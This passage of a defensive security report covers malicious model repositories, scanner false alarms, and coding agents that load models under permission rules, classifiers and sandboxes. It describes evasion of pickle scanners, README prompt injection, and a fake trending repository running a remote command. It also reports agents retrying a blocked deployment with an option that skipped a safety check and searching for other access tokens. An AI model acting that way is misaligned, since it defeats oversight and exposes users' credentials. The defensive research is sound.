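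Model cards ask people to install packages. Pradhan and colleagues found a requirements file, which lists packages to install, in 31 of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories. They propose that loaders check whether standard modules come from Python's own folders. With this check, weights-only loading blocked all 3,000 malicious models. The check would not protect against a package that also tampers with it.

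The other two attacks work only if the user has turned weights-only loading off.

### A million models and 63,000 false alarms

An error rate that looks small in a test can produce an enormous number of false alarms on a hub, because nearly all models are harmless. Suppose a hub has a million models and 100 of them are malicious. With ModelScan's results from the test by Kellas and colleagues, the expected numbers are:

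- Malicious models caught: 100 × 75/84 ≈ 89
- Harmless models flagged: 999,900 × 16/252 ≈ 63,000

The probability that a flagged model is malicious is then 89 / (89 + 63,000), or about 0.14% (roughly one in 700). At five minutes per alarm, checking them all by hand would take more than 5,000 hours.

The assumption of 100 in a million is realistic. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes MalHug, a static scanner that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 130 per million. Ali and Case found 41 in 105,000 new uploads, or about 390 per million. Neither scanner finds everything, so the true rates may be higher.

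A clean result still lowers the likelihood that a model is malicious. In the example, ModelScan passes about 937,000 models, of which 11 are malicious, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 85,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. This holds only if attackers haven't tested their files against the scanner first, which they can easily do with open-source tools.

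Zero false alarms among 252 benign models is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in a million benign models. ModelTracer flagged no benign models in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in its developers' scan of Hugging Face were false alarms.

The figure of 63,000 is only an illustration, because the test set differs from a hub. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own model classes, and a quarter of their benign models are from the YOLO family, which often uses `getattr`. Many repositories on a hub contain only safetensors files, which give a pickle scanner nothing to flag, so the false alarm rate on a whole hub could be much lower. The detection rate could also be lower, because existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious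 models, and the test therefore includes few of the attacks that scanners tend to miss.

Ali and Case measured this more directly by running four static scanners on 10,000 models from their scan and checking every model that at least one scanner flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, eight were malicious, or about one in 70. That is a much higher share than in the example, but it still leaves a reviewer with 557 false alarms. ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

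### Why pickle scanners find nothing in Python files

Scanners built for weight files report almost nothing about the custom code that `trust_remote_code` permits. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories in their study that contained custom code. None of the four reported anything in the Python files that can run during loading.

A clean pickle scan is not evidence that a repository's files are safe. Scanners mainly look for harmful code inside saved model files, and a Python source file has no pickle instructions for them to list. In November 2026, an AI-built model without weights passed a pickle scan even though its malicious code was in plain text.

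A list of forbidden imports would not work well for Python source either, because legitimate repositories use many of the same modules as malicious ones. Dynamic scanners can check this code if they load the model with `trust_remote_code` enabled, but with the same limits as for pickles.

### The case for scanning

Many attackers copy a known attack without trying to disguise it, and a static scanner detects it quickly. Ali and Case measured median scan times of 0.07 seconds per model for PickleScan and 2.3 seconds for ModelScan. At those speeds, a hub can scan every upload without requiring its users to change anything.

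Dynamic scanning takes more computing time but is also feasible. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. The spring sample from Hugging Face averaged about 2,500 uploads a day. However, ModelShield skips files over 5 GB, including many weight files of large language models.

Scanners also catch different attacks. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, ModelAudit detected 38, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the collection contains only models it had already caught. Static scanners can find code that stays inactive during a test, while a dynamic scanner can recognise a theft that uses functions not on any list. A hub that runs both can use the dynamic result to decide which static alarms a person should check first.

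Publishing an evasion method often leads developers to fix the weakness it exploits. An early method placed a malicious pickle after a harmless one, which scanners didn't read past. PickleScan's developers changed the scanner to read every pickle in a file, and it detected all five examples in the test by Pradhan and colleagues. After such a fix, attackers have to spend time finding a new method.

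A detection also gives the hub grounds to act. After Ali and Case reported the false Qwen2 model, Hugging Face removed it within two days, and Amazon, which hosted the attacker's server, also acted. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August 2026 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and opened a command line while loading. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, but it had already been downloaded 126 times.

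## What an agent permits when it loads a model

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands, to try a model from a hub. The agent proposes one command:

```bash
python -c "from transformers import AutoModel; AutoModel.from_pretrained('some-lab/hello-model', trust_remote_code=True)"
```

When an agent issues a command to load a model, the user or a permission rule has to approve or refuse it. The command's text is the same whether the Python file in the model's repository only prints "hello" or also copies the user's login keys.

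### What approving the command permits

The case against relying on a rule about the command has three premises:

1. A permission rule approves or refuses a command before it runs, on the basis of its text.
2. The effects of a model load depend on files that the command has yet to download.
3. If the load leaves a code route open, meaning any way for the download to run code, those files can do whatever the loading process can do.

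If the loader can run code from the download, a rule that approves the load command permits everything the operating system lets the process do. Let E(c, x) be the effects of command c when the download contains x, and let A be everything the process is allowed to do. The rule checks only c, so approving c permits the union of E(c, x) over every x that the hub might deliver. When downloaded code can run, that union is A.

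A rule can still block any command that contains `trust_remote_code=True`, or make harm less likely by allowing only certain publishers. Adding a commit hash to the command limits the download to one version, but the approver doesn't know what that version does until someone has examined it.

The same argument applies to other commands that run code from a repository, such as a project's tests. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents in repositories that an attacker had altered. Agents asked to run the tests completed the task in 68.7% of runs, but completed it without falling for the attack in only 34.9% of runs, the lowest rate for any type of task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes running shell commands as the broadest effect of an agent's tools, because an unrestricted command has all the user's privileges.

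Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of the people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had a rule that permits anything run with an interpreter such as Python. That rule approves the load above and every other load in Python.

### Closing the code routes

Premise 3 doesn't apply if loading the model gives downloaded code no way to run. A user can ensure this by insisting on safetensors weights, leaving `trust_remote_code` off and choosing software that renders chat templates in a sandboxed engine. The download can then supply numbers, settings and text but no Python, so nobody has to read the files or predict what they will do.

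Turning off the flag that allows remote code protects an agent only if the loader behaves as documented. In 2026, bugs in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM let repository code run with the flag off, and upgrading fixes only known bugs.

Closing the routes also rules out some models. The hello-model repository can't load this way because its model class exists only in its Python file. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, classes a task as blocked by design if the policy forbids an action the task requires. The agent should then tell the user that the model won't load under the policy. If it treats a working model as the only acceptable result, its easiest option is to turn the flag on.

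### Downloading first and inspecting the files

An agent can change premise 2 by splitting the load into two commands. The first downloads the files at a fixed commit without executing them. The second loads those same files after someone has inspected them, so whoever approves it can know what x is.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports both successful inspections and agents that skipped inspection. Bagmar and Saraf gave coding agents Python projects with attacks in the setup files and asked them to install the dependencies and check that the project worked. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and handles permissions.

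In one scenario, the README pointed to an unfamiliar package server on the same machine. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness caught the attack in all ten runs. Before refusing, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that sent secrets to another program. In a different harness, Copilot CLI, the same model with the same files caught the attack in 9 of 30 runs. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause before each command. Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code in another scenario, so the result doesn't show that Claude Code is safer in general.

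They also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks package names, sources and versions before an installation starts. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried it on, but they had designed it for those attacks. It reads the text of the `pip install` command, so it misses packages that another tool installs. They conclude that a production version should examine the full set of packages about to be installed instead of the command.

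Inspecting a model repository has the same limits as scanning one, since no method can always determine what a program will do. But an inspector can be stricter than a scanner and reject any Python file that downloads more code or whose purpose is unclear.

### Letting a model review the load

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most user approvals with a classifier, a language model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring a person to approve every command is therefore a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

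The dangerous commands in this test were recognisable from their text, but it is hard to tell from the text of a model load whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not tool output. Hostile text in a file therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also can't read a downloaded hello.py. It could read the file if the agent had written it.

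The classifier's default rules block running code from outside repositories, so it may well refuse a load with `trust_remote_code=True`. A load that exploits a bug through `config.json` looks like any other load. Anthropic has a separate check for hostile instructions in text that the agent reads, but a loading library loads the files without passing their text to the agent.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Later changes, made with the safety company Apollo Research, reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly above 17%, largely because the classifier did not check file edits. None of these tests measured how well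 the classifier judges model loads.

A reviewing model could instead read the repository's files, but it would make mistakes. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 rule-based defences and six based on language models against harmful instructions in README files in *You Told Me to Do It*. Neither type detected the instructions reliably without too many false alarms.

### Running the load in a sandbox

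A sandbox makes A smaller without contradicting any of the premises. If the loading process can't reach the network or the user's home directory, hello.py can't either, whatever it contains.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a Linux sandbox for code that agents run. It needs no administrator rights and works in four steps:

1. Sandlock creates a new process and restricts it before the program in it starts.
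2. The Linux kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders the process may read or write.
3. A filter blocks other dangerous system calls and passes on those that depend on a value known only at run time, such as the address of a connection.
4. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks that value. For a connection, it copies the address, checks the copy and uses the copy to connect, so the program can't substitute another address after the check.

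The last step avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use gap that affected Diffusers. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule, it refuses the operation.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including reads outside the permitted folders and connections to hosts not on the list, and Sandlock enforced the policy each time. Ten checks are enough to show that the basic functions work, but not how well Sandlock would resist a skilled attacker. The table gives their figures for how long each type of sandbox takes to start a command.

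| Sandbox | How it isolates a program | Approximate start time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Kernel rules and a supervisor | 6 ms |
| firejail, bubblewrap | A restricted view of the system | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | A container | 300 ms |

Sandlock barely slowed programs down once they were running. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it. But a short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor had to check it.

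Sandbox start times matter for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Loading a large model takes far longer than starting any of these sandboxes, so a user can choose one for its strength rather than its speed. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on machines that several customers share, because Sandlock doesn't protect against bugs in the Linux kernel. Their tests included Python, but they didn't test loading a model or running a program that uses a graphics processor.

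The process has to stay in the sandbox while anyone uses the model, because code in the download may not run until the first prompt, after `from_pretrained` has returned.

### Settings that weaken a sandbox

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. Anthropic explains in the documentation that permission rules apply to the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox therefore still restricts a command that does more than its name suggests.

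By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but it can read most of the computer, including files with credentials. It can contact a host only after the user or auto mode's classifier allows that host. If a user allows huggingface.co to download a model, malicious code in the model's repository could read the user's Hugging Face token and upload it to an attacker's repository on the same site, because the sandbox normally checks only the host's name. The AI-built fake Llama model sent its stolen data to Hugging Face in this way.

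Users can block access to particular credentials, or replace them with placeholders that the sandbox swaps for the real values when a request goes to an approved host. With a placeholder, code can't copy the real credential but can still use it on that host while the model runs.

An agent may also be able to leave the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude can ask to run it again outside. If the user has a rule that permits the command, the retry runs without a prompt. In manual mode, a rule that permits all Python commands could therefore let a blocked model load run again with the user's full authority. The strict sandbox mode setting disables these retries. When the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code runs commands unprotected by default, but another setting stops it from starting.

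The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's file tools or separate tool servers. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient by itself for unsupervised runs and suggests putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

### Agents that follow setup instructions

An agent may treat a model card as part of its task and follow an odd instruction where a human reader could stop. Kao and colleagues took 500 real README files and added instructions to upload a private file. A commercial agent that could control a computer carried out the instructions in up to 85% of runs, and it also followed links from the README to further instructions. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the harmful instructions, so having a person read the card may not help much.

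The malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI release on a model hub included such an instruction. According to HiddenLayer, its model card differed from OpenAI's only in its instructions to copy the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. The loader first printed fake training output. A function that supposedly checked file integrity then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.

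The command was outside the repository, so the attacker could change it without making a new commit. Pinning the repository would have kept loader.py unchanged, but not the program it downloaded. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without an error message.

The repository was first on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two auto-generated patterns. An agent that chooses models by popularity could have picked this one, though HiddenLayer doesn't report that any agent ran the script.

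Bagmar and Saraf studied another kind of setup instruction, package installation. The table adds up their results for all nine combinations of model and harness. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

| Content of the setup files | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 217 of 270 |
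| An unfamiliar package server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| A package server named only inside a requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| A package version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 |

The agents were good at recognising wrong names but poor at questioning sources. A warning in the prompt helped only with the problem it mentioned. The most detailed prompt about sources raised detection of the hidden server from 0% to 93% for three OpenAI models, but did not improve detection of vulnerable versions. Telling an agent to be careful with model downloads is therefore unlikely to cover every way those downloads can run code.

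### Agents that retry, search and work alone

When PyTorch refuses to load a checkpoint, its error message includes a way to load it without the protection. In the last row of the table, the agents always refused a package that an error message recommended. However, that message came from the untrusted project, and the agents noticed that no other file mentioned the package. PyTorch's message comes from a trusted library, and the setting it suggests, `weights_only=False`, will probably work, so agents may not refuse it as consistently.

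Anthropic has logged a similar internal incident in which a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another case, an agent whose login failed searched the computer's settings for other access tokens. Trying to download a model that requires permission could cause the same kind of login error. These are single examples, with no data on how often agents behave this way.

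No published study appears to have measured how often agents retry a refused load with `weights_only=False`, turn on `trust_remote_code` after an error, or run setup scripts from model cards. The nearest figures cover unrequested actions in general. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a test with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt omitted that statement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary benchmarks miss this behaviour because an agent that destroys important credentials still passes if it finishes the task.

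An agent usually inherits the user's credentials because it runs under the same account. Often nobody is there to stop it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

### An effect specification for loading a model

An effect specification lists what a command may read, write, contact or start. The following example covers a model with safetensors weights and an architecture that Transformers already supports. It separates the download, which needs the network, from the load, which doesn't.

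```yaml
download:
  repository: some-lab/some-model
  commit: the full 40-character hash
  files: ["*.json", "*.jinja", "*.safetensors"]
  network: the model hub, downloads only
  credentials: none
  may_write: /work/model

load_and_use:
  loader: transformers 5.17.0, torch 2.10.0
  other_packages: a reviewed list, without kernels
  flags: trust_remote_code=False
  environment: TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1
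  may_read: /work/model, Python and its packages
  may_write: /work/output
  network: none
  credentials: none
  other_programs: none

afterwards:
  - the files in /work/model have the same hashes as before
  - nothing outside /work/output has changed
  - the agent has reported any refusal without changing a setting
```

Writing these limits in the agent's prompt would probably improve its behaviour, given the effect of stating the permitted scope, but wouldn't enforce them. The sandbox has to enforce the paths, the network rule and the ban on other programs. The harness should supply a fixed loading script, because an agent that writes its own can change the flags. A separate program can compare the hashes afterwards.

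The table checks each clause against attacks and bugs from earlier in the report.

| Clause | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Changes after the commit, such as the altered templates in Mir2k's GGUF models | A commit that was malicious from the start |
| File types | Pickle checkpoints, Python modules and scripts such as start.bat | Harmful text in templates and configuration files |
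| Loader version | Known bugs, such as the kernel import through config.json | Bugs that nobody has reported |
| Flags and environment | Python imports, and unrestricted pickle loading by libraries such as Flair | Programs that override the flag, as LMDeploy did |
| Readable paths and credentials | Theft of keys and tokens | Misuse of any data the model needs for its task |
| Network | Code from a second repository, and uploads of stolen data | Data that leaves through the model's answers |
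| Other programs | Hidden command windows and cryptocurrency miners that run as separate programs | Harmful code inside the Python process |
| Conditions afterwards | Changed model files, and programs left elsewhere on the machine | Harmful content in the permitted output folder |

The commit clause doesn't cover tampering with the local cache, which Siddiq and colleagues include among their threat scenarios. If someone alters the cached files, the hash in the command stays the same, so the harness needs to compare the files with hashes from a trusted source both before and after loading.

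A network rule that permits downloads from a host normally permits uploads to it too. Sandlock can distinguish the two by the type of web request, but for encrypted connections the program has to accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read its traffic. In this specification, the download runs no repository code and has no credentials, so a failure to block uploads would expose little.

### When the model needs its own code

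Under this specification, hello-model fails to load because the download leaves out hello.py. The user can approve a second version that adds hello.py with its hash, sets `trust_remote_code=True` and keeps every other clause. Premise 3 then applies again, but the process has much less authority. The code can read the model and the installed packages, write to one folder and use processor time. It can't read the user's keys or send anything over the network.

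If the code needs to download another file while loading, the load fails. The agent should add that file to the download step and pin it, instead of allowing network access during the load. This takes longer, and some models will need several attempts, but it also produces a complete list of what the model depends on.

### What the specification cannot promise

Even the strict version doesn't guarantee that the process stays within its limits, because the safetensors reader, Transformers and the Linux kernel could all have unknown bugs. An attacker would usually need two bugs, one to run code and one to escape the sandbox, which is harder than exploiting a single flaw in a loader.

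The contents of the output folder are also uncontrolled. With the second version, the model's code could save a Python file there, and the agent might later run that file outside the sandbox. Sandlock can hold back all the files a program writes until the user keeps or discards them, but someone still has to judge which are safe. Accepting only plain data in a fixed format makes that judgment easier.

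The agent also reads the model's answers. A hidden instruction in the chat template can make the model suggest a command, and the agent might run it with its own permissions, which the limits on the loading process don't restrict. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock has this weakness in any chain of sandboxed programs, because it restricts what each program can do but not what it passes to the next. If the user gives the model private data to summarise, the answer can contain that data, and an agent with network access can send it elsewhere.
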